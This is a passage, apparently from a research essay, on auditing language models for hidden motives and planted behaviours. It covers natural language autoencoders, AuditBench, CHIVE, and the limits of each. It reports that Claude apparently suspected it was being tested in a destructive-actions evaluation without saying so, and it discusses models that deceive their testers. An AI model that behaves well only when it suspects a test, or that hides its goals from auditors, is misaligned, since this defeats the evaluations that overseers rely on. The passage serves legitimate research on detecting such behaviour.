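Tools have a clearer advantage in the game with the hidden motive. Anthropic reports that auditors without the training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one. Most attempts still failed, but few other methods worked at all. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behavioural tests are unreliable against a model that deceives its testers. Editing prompts would not help much if a model behaved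 well because it suspected a test. In one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, though Claude never mentioned it. The figure for real conversations was below 1%.

Nobody can check those descriptions directly, and expectations may also affect the tool itself. Its training begins with summaries in which Claude imagines what a model might be thinking as it reads a text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the effect of bad first guesses. A tool that started from entirely implausible guesses learned to reconstruct activations nearly as well as the others, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for themes that recur across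 many descriptions and to confirm them by other means.

### Planted rules are rules somebody thought of

Researchers can only plant rules that they have thought of and can describe clearly enough for a judge to recognise in an auditor's report. Each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench can be described in one sentence. Most are things that people who study AI already worry about, and an AI auditor was probably trained on the same literature. It may score well partly by guessing what such researchers would plant, much as agents scored against published circuit labels could guess a sensible algorithm. A useful comparison would be to have the auditor make its ten guesses without access to the model.

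Better methods do not necessarily remove this limit. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, developed a test that can detect a behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what situation triggers it, but the auditor still has to name the behaviour. They tried the test on both natural and planted behaviours, with some success.

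A natural shortcut may be hard to describe. The pneumonia detector could recognise a hospital from almost any part of a scan, which would be hard to specify as a planted behaviour. Success on planted rules is therefore weak evidence that an auditor would find such a shortcut. Failure is more informative, because an auditor who misses a rule that fits in a sentence will probably also miss rules that are harder to describe.

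CHIVE can find rules that nobody would have thought to plant, such as reading a function's range from the names of its inputs. But it found that rule because Gemma's answer was wrong. If the names had matched the arithmetic, Gemma could have reached the right range by the same shortcut, and nothing would have led the screening model to pick it out.
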